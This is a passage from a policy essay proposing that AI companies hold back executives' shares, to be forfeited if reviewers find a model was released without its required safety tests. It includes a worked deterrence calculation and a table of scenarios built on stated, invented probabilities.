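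Reviewing every release makes the split trial more practical, because the panel can no longer infer from the existence of a review that something went wrong. The first panel would still know about a famous disaster, but many verdicts would come before any harm appeared.

The cost would probably be modest. METR's eleven-week inquiry at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks of work. Even if every major release required several times as much, the expense would be small for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

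### Putting numbers on the design

Take an executive who would gain $20 million by releasing a model now without finishing the required tests. Assume that reviewers would find her at fault 70% of the time if she did this, and 5% of the time if she finished them. Being careless therefore raises her chance of losing the shares by 65 percentage points. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss in five years counts for 0.784 of its face value. The deterrence condition becomes

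(0.70 − 0.05) × $50 million × 0.784 > $20 million

The left side is $25.5 million, so she finishes the tests. The probabilities are invented, and the table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Expected loss from carelessness ($ million) | Enough to outweigh $20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 25.5 | Yes |
| The shares are held for ten years | Just under 20 | Narrowly no |
| Reviewers fault one careful executive in four | 17.6 | No |
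| Reviewers catch only 35% of careless executives | 11.8 | No |
| Fault is a matter of judgement (30% if careless, 15% if careful) | 5.9 | No |
| Reviews happen only after a disaster | 2.8 | No |
| The company reimburses 90% of her loss | 2.5 | No |

The "only after a disaster" case assumes that careless releases carry a 2% chance of disaster each year and careful ones 0.5%, and that she loses all the held-back shares if any disaster occurs. Waiting for a disaster removes almost nine-tenths of the deterrent, while doubling the holding period removes about a fifth. Reimbursement removes slightly more than waiting for a disaster does, but it is easier to prevent because a contract or a law can forbid it.

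The scheme is much better at enforcing rules than at punishing poor judgement. Most reviewers would interpret the evidence of a missing test in the same way. They would disagree more about whether good test results justified a release, so careless executives would be more likely to escape a penalty and careful ones would be more likely to be wrongly penalised. If an inquiry had a 30% chance of finding against a careless executive and a 15% chance of finding against a careful one, the company would have to hold back about $170 million to outweigh the same $20 million gain.

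She must also believe the 70%, and until reviewers have cancelled somebody's shares, she may reasonably suspect that they never will. If she is responsible for five releases a year, holding back $50 million for each would tie up $1.25 billion at a time. A single $50 million pool covering all of them would be more realistic, but if reviewers cancelled it over one release, she would have nothing left to lose on the others.

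Her gain, B, is the most important assumption because it varies far more than anything else in the calculation. An Anthropic founder with $20 billion in shares gains $1 billion if an early release raises the share price by 5%. To outweigh that, the company would have to hold back almost $2 billion of the founder's shares, about a tenth of the total. With these probabilities, the percentage held back must be roughly twice the expected percentage increase in the founder's wealth from the release.

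A tenth is possible, since founders often accept limits on when they can sell their shares. But they already own most of these shares, so the company would need their consent, and Anthropic's founders control just over half of the general shareholder vote. A law could require the scheme of every developer, which would also stop founders from escaping it by moving to a rival. Altman owns no shares and says he wants to leave a mark, so in his case there is no obvious sum to put in place of B.

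For employed executives, the board can reduce B directly. If $15 million of the $20 million is a bonus for launching by a certain date, the company can stop offering it. Even the weaker deterrent for matters of judgement, worth $5.9 million, would then exceed the remaining gain of $5 million.
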